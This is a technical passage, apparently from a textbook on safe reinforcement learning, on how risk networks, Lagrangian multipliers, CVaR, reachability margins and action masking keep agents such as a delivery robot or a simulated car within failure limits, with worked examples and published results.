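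Using the minimum risk of later actions makes the estimate too low for an agent that keeps taking risks. Suppose a robot passes ten places. At each one, it can hurry, with a 5% chance of falling, or take care, with no chance of falling. The estimated risk of hurrying is 5% everywhere because it is calculated as if the robot will take care at every later place. A 5% limit on each action's estimated risk therefore allows the robot to hurry every time, and if it does, it falls on about 40% of its trips. The minimum is the right choice if the agent switches to its safest behaviour after the next action.

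Assuming the highest-reward continuation means assuming that the agent next takes the action a′ with the highest Q(s′, a′). This correctly predicts the risk for an agent that ignores danger, but overestimates it for an agent with a risk limit. With a limit of 1%, both of the robot's routes from S appear too dangerous, with predicted risks of 0.10 and 0.05, although the robot could take the long route and be careful, without any risk.

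The remaining option is to assume the policy the agent actually follows. *MESA* averages the estimate over the actions the current policy would take in s′. This average requires only s′ from a stored transition, so old transitions remain usable. Srinivasan and colleagues instead store the next action with each transition and use it in the target.

With stored actions, the risk network's predictions depend on which policy produced the data. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that experience from early training can make the network too pessimistic. The agent behaves almost randomly at first, so even a cautious action is often followed by a reckless one that leads to failure. In the delivery example, going long would look dangerous because the robot used to hurry at M.

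The risk network needs training data that includes failures to learn which actions are dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore let the agent explore freely in a practice environment. They also regularly run extra episodes in which the agent may choose only actions with an estimated risk below the limit, and they train the risk network on these episodes. The network thus predicts the risk of a policy that depends on its own estimates, so the policy changes when the estimates change.

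The risk estimates depend on the limit. If the robot hurries whenever the limit allows, a limit of 1% makes it take care at M, and the risk of going long is 0. With a limit of 6%, it hurries at M, and the risk is 0.05. If a designer changes the limit after training, the estimates still describe the old policy until the network has learned from new data.

### When the two networks assume different policies

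The two networks' estimates can depend on different next actions if Q-learning is run separately on each signal, which is the obvious way to train them. The reward network uses the maximum over next actions and the risk network uses the minimum. In the delivery example, the reward network's estimate for going long is then 8.55, which is correct only if the robot hurries. The risk network's estimate is 0, which is correct only if the robot takes care. The robot can't do both, so the estimates wrongly imply that the long route is worth 8.55 at no risk.

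No policy achieves both the full return and zero risk. If the robot hurries on a fraction p of its trips, it earns 8.28 + 0.27p with a risk of 0.05p.

Such a mismatch can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the owner accepts no risk, and there is a third route, worth 8.4, on which the robot never falls. The long route looks better at 8.55, so the robot takes it. At M it detects that hurrying is risky, so it takes care, and its trip is worth only 8.28, less than the third route.

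An agent can get stuck if its reward and risk estimates are based on different future actions. Suppose that the robot can only take the short route, worth 9.0 with a risk of 0.10, or wait. It chooses the action with the highest Q − λQ_C, where the multiplier λ is the weight on risk. For λ = 20, going scores 9.0 − 20 × 0.10 = 7.0. The reward network's estimate for waiting is 0.9 × 9.0 = 8.1, which is correct if the robot goes at the next step. The risk network's estimate for waiting is 0, which is correct if the robot keeps waiting. Waiting therefore scores 8.1, so the robot waits at this step and at every later one. If both estimates were based on the robot going at the next step, waiting would score 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, and the robot would set off.

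Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state with this effect an attractor. In their example, the agent can reach only one of two goals, each worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a separate network for each goal, waiting has a total value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each network's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that network's goal next. Going to either goal has a total value of only 1. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if no network gives any action a lower value than waiting for a step. A risk network usually doesn't meet this condition, because waiting is often the safest action.

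The general problem was known before deep Q-networks. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents made of several learners, each with its own reward. A central program adds up their Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum. If each learner uses Sarsa, whose targets contain the action the agent actually took, the Q-values all assume the same policy and add up to that policy's value for the combined reward. The agent then reaches the best overall policy. If each learner instead uses Q-learning on its own reward, the Q-values assume different policies, and no single policy may be able to achieve their sum. The agent's behaviour is then suboptimal.

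The solution is to choose one next action and use it in both targets. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, do this in a DQN that has a separate network for each type of reward. For a reward network and a risk network, the targets become

a⁺ = the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − λQ_C(s′, a′; θ⁻)

y = r + γ Q(s′, a⁺; θ⁻)

y_C = c + γ_C (1 − c) Q_C(s′, a⁺; θ⁻)

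With λ = 2, hurrying at M scores 9.4 and taking care scores 9.2, so both networks' estimates are for a robot that hurries there. The long route then has a value of 8.55 and a risk of 0.05 (with γ_C = 1). With λ = 10, hurrying scores 9.0, less than taking care, so both estimates are for a robot that takes care, and the route's value is 8.28 and its risk is 0. Geibel and Wysotzki's tabular algorithm, described in the next section, already used the same next action for both estimates.

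Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the shared action with separate maxima in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where taking the treasure ends the episode. The agents with a shared action learned the best policy. The agent with separate maxima stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, which is the mistake the theory predicts. Its gold network was trained as if the agent would collect the gold later, and its treasure network as if the agent would take the treasure next. Every action that delayed the end of the episode therefore seemed to lead to both. The learning curves average five runs.

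Earlier work found that separate maxima sped up learning considerably in a simplified Pac-Man game. But when Laroche and colleagues added noise to the game, separate maxima became very unstable, while a shared action still worked.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table and all components share an action, every component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy. The proof assumes the same discount factor for all components, but designers often want a reward discount factor of 0.99 and undiscounted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that an algorithm with two discount factors may oscillate. The choice of γ_C affects both whether training converges and what the output means.

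### Variance and the worst outcomes

Some researchers use "risk" for something other than the probability of failure. In finance and in much of the older literature on risk-sensitive control, it means the variance of the return:

Var(G) = E[ (G − E[G])² ]

An agent can then maximise E[G] − k Var(G), where k sets how much it dislikes variation. Geibel and Wysotzki object that this measures unpredictability rather than danger. In their grid world, a policy that ran into the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that reached the goals as fast as possible. The delivery example shows the same thing if one adds a robot that always walks off the stairs:

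| Policy | Probability of falling | Variance of return | Average falls in the worst 10% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Long, hurry | 0.05 | 3.85 | 0.5 |
| Long, care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fall | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By variance, always falling is as good as never falling.

The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a fixed share α of the worst outcomes. For a total cost C with a continuous distribution, the formula is

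CVaR_α(C) = E[ C | C ≥ q ]

where q is the level that C exceeds with probability α. If C can only be 0 or 1, CVaR is the probability of failure divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. It then adds nothing to the probability and loses information once it reaches 1. It becomes useful when some failures are worse than others or when costs add up.

Suppose one driver scrapes the kerb once on every fifth trip, and another scrapes it 20 times on one trip in a hundred. Both average 0.2 scrapes per trip, so a limit on expected cost does not distinguish between them. The probability of scraping on a trip is 20% for the first driver and 1% for the second. CVaR, here the average over the worst 5% of trips, is 1 scrape for the first and 4 for the second. The second driver is therefore safer by probability but more dangerous by CVaR. The right measure depends on whether 20 scrapes are much worse than one.

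Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, apply this idea in an algorithm called Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. Its risk network predicts the distribution of future cost, and the agent must keep the CVaR below a limit. With α = 1, this is the ordinary limit on expected cost. In the simpler version, the network predicts only the mean Q_C and the variance V_C and assumes a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, which gives

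CVaR_α = Q_C + (φ(z)/α) √V_C

where z is the point below which a share α of the standard normal distribution lies, and φ(z) is the height of its curve there. For the second driver, this gives 4.3 at α = 0.05, close to the true value of 4. At α = 0.01 it gives 5.5, whereas the true value is 20. Yang and colleagues note that this version may underestimate the cost. Their other version uses a quantile network, as described for rewards in an earlier section. It behaved more cautiously and did better in environments where the costs were not normally distributed.

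*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distribution of safety costs from the transitions in each training batch instead of using a separate cost network. It calculates the distribution's CVaR and adds a penalty based on it to the loss of a quantile-based Q-network. In simulation, a mobile robot reached its goal more often and collided less with this method than with methods that ignored the tail of the cost distribution. The method saves computation, but the trained agent has no separate risk estimate for each action that a designer could inspect or compare with a limit.

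### The worst safety margin on a path

Reachability methods replace the probability with a distance from failure. They start from a safety margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive in safe states and negative after a violation. The value of an action is the smallest margin on the path that follows:

Q(s, a) = min( h(s), Q(s′, a′) )

The recursion has the same form as a Bellman equation, but with a minimum in place of the sum. If a robot's distances from a stair edge on successive steps are 30, 5 and 20 centimetres, the value at the first step is 5 centimetres.

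Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use this kind of value to monitor a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by imitating demonstrations. Their margin combines how well the camera sees the object, how closely the view resembles the training data, and how good the grip would be. They trained the network on about 500 simulated attempts per task, about 40% of which failed. When the value approaches zero, the program adjusts the arm's movement to raise it. With this correction, the arm succeeded consistently under disturbances that had made it fail.

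A risk network can learn from every near miss if it is trained to predict a margin, such as the robot's distance from the stairs. The cost signal is 0 whether the robot passes the stairs at 5 centimetres or at 5 metres, so a network trained only on that signal can't learn the difference until a robot falls. Someone has to define and measure the margin, though, which is easy for a distance but hard for something like a patient's condition.

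The margin also doesn't give the probability of failure. Jang and colleagues criticise reachability values for this, because an agent that relies on them may be too cautious. When outcomes are random, averaging can also make an action look too safe. On the short route, the robot falls on one trip in ten. If a delivery has a margin of 1 and a fall has a margin of −1, the route's average worst margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is well above zero.

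Ahmed and Begum also discount the margin, using min(h, γQ) in the recursion. Discounting never changes the sign of an exact value, so a future violation still gives a negative value, however distant it is. But it shrinks both positive and negative values. On a path of 300 steps with a margin of 1 throughout, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value at the start to about 0.05. Long safe paths and distant failures therefore both have values close to zero, where a small estimation error can reverse the sign.

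When the dynamics are known and deterministic, a program can calculate the worst margin instead of learning it. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a backup policy that steers towards a small region known to be safe. At each step, the program simulates this policy for a time T and computes

h_T(s) = min( smallest margin during the time T, margin inside the safe region at the end )

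If the result is at least zero, the agent can still retreat safely. The program restricts the agent's next action so that this remains true. Here the value assumes that the agent will continue safely, and the agent is able to do so.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning to reach the safe region quickly, which lets the agent move more freely than with a hand-designed backup. Mistakes in that training don't make the system unsafe, because the program simulates what the backup policy would do. In simulated tests, including a quadrotor with ten state variables, the agents stayed safe in every run and earned more reward than every method they were compared with. The guarantee requires an exact model of how the system moves. A robot that sometimes slips at random on the short route has no such model, so it can only estimate how often it will fall.

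## Combining reward and risk with a weight

A reward network and a risk network give the agent two numbers for each action, but the agent needs a single ranking to choose by. One way to get it is to multiply the risk by a weight and subtract it from the value:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest score. The multiplier λ is the amount of return the agent would give up to avoid a failure that is otherwise certain. At M, hurrying is worth 0.3 more than taking care but raises the risk of failure by 0.05, so the robot hurries only if λ is below 6.

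Choosing λ by hand would be no easier than choosing a fixed penalty. The designer therefore sets a limit on the cost per episode, and the program searches for a λ that keeps the cost within that limit.

### Adjusting the multiplier

The program runs a number of episodes, averages their cost, and changes λ in proportion to the difference from the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Here C is the average cost per episode, d is the risk limit for an episode, and α is a learning rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and α = 10. If the robot fell on 12 of its last 100 trips, λ rises by 10 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.7. If it fell on 2 of them, λ drops by 0.3. The maximum keeps λ from going below 0, because with a negative λ, falls would raise the score.

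The rule comes from the Lagrangian, a function that turns a problem with a limit into one without:

L(π, λ) = return of π − λ (cost of π − d)

For a given λ, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest L. Meanwhile, the program adjusts λ to lower L. When the cost is above the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so the program raises λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the limit.

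The program updates λ using the falls it counts rather than the risk network's estimates, so the method can tolerate some errors in the risk network. If every estimate were half the true risk, λ would settle at twice its usual value and the robot would behave the same. A change in λ does not cancel out errors that differ from action to action.

As with a fixed penalty, a DQN with only one network has to relearn its estimates whenever λ changes. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Learn from Risk* that storing rewards and costs separately keeps the replay buffer valid, but the network still has to relearn. With two networks, neither training signal contains λ. If λ rises from 5 to 10, the short route's reward estimate stays at 9.0 and its risk estimate at 0.10, and its score drops immediately from 8.5 to 8.0.

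The estimates are fully independent of λ only if each network picks its own next action for its target. If both targets use the action with the highest score, λ affects which action that is. The stored transitions remain valid, but the networks need some retraining whenever a new λ changes the agent's preferred action.

Keeping λ out of the training signals also makes it easy to try several weights on one trained model. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for teams of agents and records the reward and cost at each value of λ.

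### Raising the weight on reward from zero

Geibel and Wysotzki put the weight on the reward instead. Their score is ξQ − Q_C, which ranks the actions in the same way as Q − λQ_C with λ = 1/ξ. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Set ξ to 0, so that the agent ignores the reward and learns the policy with the lowest risk. If this policy exceeds the limit, the problem has no solution as stated.
2. Raise ξ a little and continue learning from the current estimates until the greedy policy is stable.
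3. Repeat step 2 until the risk in some relevant state exceeds the limit, and keep the last policy that met it.

For each value of ξ, both estimates use the same greedy action, the one with the highest score in the next state. If two actions tie, the agent chooses the one with the higher Q.

The search starts from the safest policy and moves towards riskier ones, whereas a method whose multiplier starts at 0 begins with a policy that ignores risk. However, the agent still has to fail while it learns which actions are risky.

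Geibel and Wysotzki first tried a tabular version of the algorithm on a 6-by-6 grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is next to the error states, near the corner where the two edges meet, and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent moves in one of four directions, but with probability 0.21 it slips and goes in one of the other three. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor for rewards is 0.9. The risk from every square that is not an error state had to be at most 0.13.

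The policy with the lowest risk met this limit everywhere and had a mean value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but broke the limit on two squares. From one of these squares, the nearer goal is three steps away along the edge, and each step has a 7% chance of ending in an error state if all wrong directions are equally likely. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with an intermediate policy that kept all 25 squares within the limit. The test was easy, because even the policy with the lowest risk had a mean value only 4% below the highest.

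The second problem was a tank that feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. Over 16 time steps, the controller should keep the outflow close to 0.8 and must keep the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75 despite random inflows. Neural networks replaced the lookup tables. Geibel and Wysotzki compared the results with those of an earlier method by Li and colleagues, which calculates a solution from a model of the tank. The table shows the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

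| Method | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The results for the learning method are averages over ten training runs, each with 1,000 test episodes. The controller that takes the tank level as input did best, but it could adjust to the actual inflow, whereas the method of Li and colleagues fixes the whole schedule in advance. The learned fixed schedule is the fairer comparison with their method, and it did better at one limit and worse at the other. However, the learning method did not require the distribution of the inflows.

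In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within certain ranges. The lowest risk the agent achieved was 6.2%. A designer who wanted a risk limit of 5% would have found at ξ = 0 that the agent could not meet it, at least with the information it had. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that adding the inflow rates or past measurements to the state would lower the minimum risk.

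### SafeDQN for driving

Schmidt and colleagues applied the multiplier to deep Q-networks in SafeDQN. (A 2026 paper, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, uses the same name for a different algorithm with one network.) SafeDQN trains a reward network and a risk network on the same transitions from a replay buffer. The reward target uses the highest Q at the next state, and the risk target uses the lowest Q_C, so the two networks assume different policies from the next state onward. Both networks use eight-step targets and a discount factor of 0.99. Every 2,000 steps, the program updates λ based on the crashes in recent episodes and a limit of 0.001 crashes per episode.

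The paper gives the score as Q + λQ_C. A crash has a cost of +1 and λ is positive, so this formula would make the agent prefer dangerous actions. The score should be Q − λQ_C, which is presumably what the program used.

The agent drove a car in six simulated traffic scenarios: turning left, turning right, going through a roundabout, driving along a highway, merging onto a highway, and leaving a highway at a split. It chose between changing lanes, setting a target speed and doing nothing, while simpler controls did the steering. The simulation made a random car ahead brake hard every three seconds so that the traffic was less predictable. At each step, the agent received a reward equal to its speed as a fraction of the maximum. It also received 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a crash or a wrong turn.

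Because the reward included a penalty for crashes, SafeDQN's reward network also learned to avoid them, and each crash lowered the score twice, through Q and through Q_C. The penalty gave the ordinary methods a fair chance to learn safe driving, but it makes the risk network's contribution harder to tell.

The multiplier λ could also barely decrease during training. It started at 100 with a learning rate of 1, and the 2 million training steps allowed 1,000 updates. Even without any crashes, each update would lower λ by only 0.001, so it would end at 99. The updates could raise the weight after crashes, but they could not lower it enough to test whether a much smaller weight would work.

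Schmidt and colleagues trained every method four times on each scenario. One of these methods, RCPO+, combines PPO with an adjustable multiplier and separate value estimates for reward and cost. The table gives the highest return and the crash rate at that point, averaged over the runs.

| Scenario | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78, 0% | 141, 8% | 149, 4% | 150, 0% |
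| Right turn | 74, 30% | 111, 10% | 71, 4% | 156, 0% |
| Roundabout | 42, 4% | 118, 18% | 66, 6% | 44, 0% |
| Highway-Drive | 14, 20% | 144, 20% | 153, 16% | 107, 18% |
| Highway-Merge | 4, 0% | 45, 2% | 21, 0% | 5, 0% |
| Highway-Split | 40, 0% | 148, 6% | 66, 0% | 132, 0% |

SafeDQN had no crashes in five scenarios, and the ordinary DQN had none in three. SafeDQN was clearly safer than DQN only in the right turn, and perhaps in the roundabout. It had the highest returns of the four methods in the two turns. In the roundabout and on Highway-Merge, its returns were far lower than PPO's, so its low crash rate there came with poor driving. Returns varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about 50 for SafeDQN in the right turn and on two of the highway tasks.

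SafeDQN failed on Highway-Drive, where it crashed in 18% of episodes, about as often as the other methods. Schmidt and colleagues note that even random driving does fairly well in this scenario. A random driver is slower than the traffic, and the cars around it can adjust to its lane changes. They suspect that PPO benefits from choosing its actions partly at random, while a DQN has to find one good action for every situation.

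In another version, both targets use the next action with the best combined score. This version earned more reward in the roundabout (97 instead of 44) and oscillated less, but it crashed in 38% of episodes on Highway-Drive. Sharing the action should make the estimates more consistent, as in the grid world of Juozapaitis and colleagues, but it showed no clear advantage in these four runs per scenario.

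Schmidt and colleagues checked the risk network by treating it as an alarm that goes off when Q_C exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of crashes in which the alarm went off at the last action beforehand. Precision is the share of alarms followed immediately by a crash.

| Scenario | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 |
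| Highway-Merge | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Highway-Drive | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Highway-Split | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On Highway-Drive, about four alarms in five were false by this measure, which fits the agent's poor performance there. The high precision elsewhere means less than it seems to, partly because the samples came from the replay buffer, which also supplies the training data. The measure also counts an alarm two steps before an unavoidable crash as false, although it is correct. A precision of 0.98 therefore means that hardly any alarms came earlier than the last action before a crash. An alarm at that point helps only if a different action can still prevent the crash.

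The separate risk network let Schmidt and colleagues examine which cars influenced the risk estimate. Many agents sensibly based it on nearby cars that might cross their path. But both networks reacted strongly to small changes in the input, which could lead to wrong decisions.

### How many episodes without a failure are enough

Each crash rate in SafeDQN's table comes from 100 test episodes per run. If the true crash rate is p, the probability of seeing no crash in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A run with no crashes is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost 3%, nearly thirty times SafeDQN's limit of 0.1%.

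Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of episodes that a claim requires, which is roughly 3/p:

| Claimed failure rate | Episodes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one failure occurs during the test, the number of episodes needed for a 0.1% upper limit rises to about 4,700. SafeDQN's four runs total 400 episodes, which together give an upper limit of about 0.7% for their average crash rate, seven times the 0.1% target.

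The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the policy for its results in the same test, but Schmidt and colleagues did. They evaluated each agent repeatedly during training, kept only the versions with crash rates in the lowest tenth of the run, and reported the highest return among those. A policy that truly crashes in 2% of episodes has a 13% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash. If a run contained 40 such versions, about five would show no crashes. Testing the chosen version on new episodes would avoid this problem.

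### Policies that no weight selects

An adjustable multiplier saves the designer from guessing a penalty, but it doesn't necessarily reach policies that a penalty misses. Geibel and Wysotzki show that if both estimates share the next action and the discount factor, weighting selects the same policies as a fixed penalty of 1/ξ, or λ, for each failure. In the delivery example, the owner accepts a risk of 5% per trip, and the best deterministic policy within this limit is to go long and hurry. The robot's choices for different values of λ (with undiscounted risk) are:

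| Multiplier λ | Shared next action | Separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| below 4.5 | short | short |
| 4.5 to 6 | short | long, hurry |
| 6 to 7.2 | short | long, care |
| above 7.2 | long, care | long, care |

With a shared next action, no value of λ selects the 5% policy, just as no fixed penalty did. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm would raise ξ until the robot switched to the short route, find that the risk had risen to 10%, and keep the policy of taking care.

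Separately trained networks do select the 5% policy when λ is between 4.5 and 6, and the multiplier update would stop there because the cost equals the limit. They select it only because their estimates are based on different continuation policies, which makes the long route appear to be worth 8.55 at no risk. When λ is above 6, the reward network still estimates 8.55, although the robot now takes care at M and earns only 8.28.

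A robot that may choose at random can do better than any of these policies. Suppose it tosses a coin at S and takes the short route on heads and the long route with care on tails. Its expected return is then (9.0 + 8.28)/2 = 8.64 with a risk of 5%, whereas hurrying has an expected return of 8.55 at the same risk.

The same 8.64 appears in the Lagrangian. For λ below 7.2, the best policy is to take the short route, with L = 9 − λ(0.10 − 0.05). For λ above 7.2, the best policy is to take care, with L = 8.28 + 0.05λ. The best policy's L is lowest at λ = 7.2, where it equals 8.64. Proofs that weighting solves the constrained problem usually refer to this value, which only a random choice achieves in the example. At λ = 7.2 the two routes have the same score, so maximizing the score does not lead a DQN to choose each of them half the time.

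Geibel and Wysotzki cite a theorem that, for a single limit, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, an optimal policy needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. They still chose deterministic policies, partly because these make the agent's behaviour predictable. The robot's owner might also prefer a deterministic policy, because the coin toss meets the limit only on average, and whenever it comes up heads the robot takes a trip with a 10% risk.

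Geibel and Wysotzki also suggested letting the weight depend on the state. With λ = 10 at S and λ = 5 at M, the robot hurries at M because hurrying scores 9.25 and the alternative scores 9.2. At S, the long route scores 8.55 − 0.5 = 8.05 and the short route 8.0, so the robot goes long and the owner gets the 5% policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea by training another network to output a multiplier for each state, in order to enforce a limit in every state rather than on average.

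### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the delivery example with a shared next action, λ never converges. Suppose the robot adapts immediately to each new λ, and the multiplier's learning rate is 10. At λ = 7.0, the robot takes the short route, its cost is 0.10, and λ rises to 7.5. The robot then acts carefully, its cost is 0, and λ falls back to 7.0. The average risk over training is 5%, but the final policy has a risk of either 10% or 0, depending on when training stops. Keeping both policies and choosing between them by coin toss would give a risk of 5%.

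Oscillation also occurs in problems that have a suitable λ, because the agent needs time to react. While it is still learning to be careful, its cost stays above the limit and λ keeps rising. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high, the agent becomes overcautious, and λ starts a slow decline that can lead to the next round of failures. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual update as integral control, a term from engineering for a controller that adds up past errors. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its change:

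λ = K_I × (sum of errors) + K_P × (current error) + K_D × (change in error)

where the error is the measured cost minus the limit. Suppose that the limit is 0.05, that the robot's cost falls in four steps from 0.30 to the limit, and that all three coefficients are 20:

| Cost | Error | λ, integral term only | λ, all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 9 | 8 |
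| 0.05 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

With all three terms, λ is high from the start and begins to fall before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that this method performs better and is less sensitive to its settings than earlier methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

However, the new terms add settings. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the documentation of a later collection of such tasks, warns that too large a proportional coefficient makes λ oscillate and too large a derivative coefficient makes it react to noise. A low starting value of λ delays the search for safe policies.

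The sum of errors can also become very large if the limit is strict and the first policies are dangerous. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with an average that gives recent errors more weight. After ten errors of 0.25, the sum is 2.5, but the average cannot exceed 0.25. However, the average shrinks once the violations stop, and so does λ. The agent would have to keep exceeding the limit slightly to hold λ at a positive level.

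A simpler measure is to keep λ between a lower and an upper bound, as *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This restricts how far λ can overshoot, but if the upper bound is too low, the agent never meets its limit. Updating λ rarely, as in SafeDQN, gives the networks time to adjust to each new value. Schmidt and colleagues found this stable and efficient, although SafeDQN still oscillated at times.

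Geibel and Wysotzki observed oscillations even with a fixed weight when reward and risk had different discount factors. In preliminary experiments, their agent switched between sensible policies without becoming very bad in between. On the grid, it settled down as the learning rate approached zero. Their compromise, which learns from a discounted risk but checks the limit with an undiscounted one, removes this cause of oscillation.

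### How much the weight contributes

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested weighted methods on simulated intersections without traffic lights. Steering and acceleration were continuous actions, so the agents used Soft Actor-Critic rather than a DQN. Each trained agent drove 500 test episodes for each of three tasks, and the table shows average collision rates.

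| Method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 15.2% |
| With an extra safety term in the reward | 13.7% |
| With a multiplier | 12.6% |
| With a multiplier and corrected actions | 7.6% |
| With a better network for traffic data only | 4.3% |
| With all three additions | 1.6% |

The last row combines the multiplier, the corrected actions and the better network. The multiplier alone was barely better than the safety term in the reward, and the difference is small compared with the variation of about 4 percentage points between training runs. Correcting actions whose estimated risk exceeded 0.05 seems to have helped more. The largest improvement came from a network that could better process a changing number of surrounding cars. Leng and colleagues also trained two risk networks and used the higher estimate, to make the agent less likely to underestimate a danger.

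### An augmented Lagrangian for wireless control

Another way to strengthen a weight is to add a quadratic penalty, which gives an augmented Lagrangian. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one in a DQN that controls drones and radio equipment. There is no separate risk network. The program subtracts a penalty from the training target of a single Q-network whenever the agent breaks a limit by an amount g:

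penalty = νg + (ρ/2)g²

The multiplier ν rises after violations, as λ does. The coefficient ρ starts at 0.05 and grows by 10% at a time, reaching its maximum of 100,000 after about 150 increases. For a violation of 2 and ν = 1, the penalty is 2.1 at first and 12 once ρ has grown to 5. For limits on totals, such as average energy use, the penalty has only the linear term.

One network learns both the reward and the penalties, so its estimates become outdated whenever ν or ρ changes. SafeDQN avoids this problem by using two networks. Peng and colleagues argue that replay still smooths out sudden changes in the penalties better than training only on fresh data. They also prove that violations disappear as ρ approaches infinity. The proof assumes that a policy that meets a limit in total also meets it at each step on average, which they concede looks stringent.

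In the first test, five drones had to keep their distance, exchange warning messages and send data to a ground station. The table shows results from 100 test episodes.

| | Ordinary DQN | PPO with a multiplier | Augmented Lagrangian DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance violations | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Successful broadcasts | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Successful warning messages | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| Data rate (Mbps) | 65 | 65 | 50 |

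A safety shield checked every movement and made a drone hover if it was about to come too close to another, so the zero in the first row is not evidence that the penalty worked. Without the shield, the agent eventually learned to keep its distance but crashed while exploring. Its data rate in training was also lower, at 48 Mbps instead of 55. The shield didn't ensure that messages arrived, so the message delivery results are better evidence of what the policy learned.

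Peng and colleagues then used the trained networks with larger groups of drones, without further training. The policy had met its limit in every test episode with five drones, but it missed the limit with six, when only 84% of broadcasts succeeded. With ten drones, 52% succeeded. The data rate fell from 40 to 3.5 Mbps. Peng and colleagues attribute the decline to the five available frequency bands, which more than five drones cannot share without interference.

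The second test was an emergency radio system that reflects signals around collapsed buildings. The augmented Lagrangian DQN provided a sufficient signal to all users in 100% of the test episodes, compared with 81% for an ordinary DQN, but it used 10.0 watts instead of 6.8. This test also had 100 episodes, so the true failure rate could still be almost 3%.

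## Blocking actions whose risk is too high

When an agent subtracts weighted risk from value, a large enough reward can outweigh any risk. Another way to use the two networks is to set a limit d on the estimated risk of each action. The agent discards every action above the limit and takes the one with the highest value among the rest:

permitted(s) = { a : Q_C(s, a) ≤ d }

chosen action = the permitted action with the highest Q(s, a)

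Blocking actions in this way is called action masking. The program usually sets the values of forbidden actions to minus infinity before it picks the action with the highest value. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) does this in a DQN that assigns tasks in a factory, and applies the same mask to random exploratory actions. In that system, the state of the assembly line shows which assignments are impossible, but a risk network only provides estimates, so a mask based on it can be wrong.

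In the delivery example, a risk limit of 5% blocks the short route, which has a risk of 0.10. It allows the long route, whose risk is 0 or 0.05 depending on the continuation policy. At M it also allows hurrying, which has a risk of exactly 0.05, and the robot hurries because that has the higher value. The result is the 5% policy that no fixed penalty could produce, and the designer doesn't have to search for a multiplier.

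But the method requires accurate risk estimates. If the network's output for hurrying drifts from 0.050 to 0.051, the robot takes care instead. If every estimate is half the true risk, the short route's estimated risk is 0.05, so the robot takes that route and falls on 10% of its trips. These falls would raise an adjustable multiplier, but they don't change a fixed limit.

If the mask wrongly allows a dangerous action, the agent eventually fails and the risk network learns from the failure. But if the mask wrongly blocks a harmless action, the agent never takes it and gets no new evidence about it.

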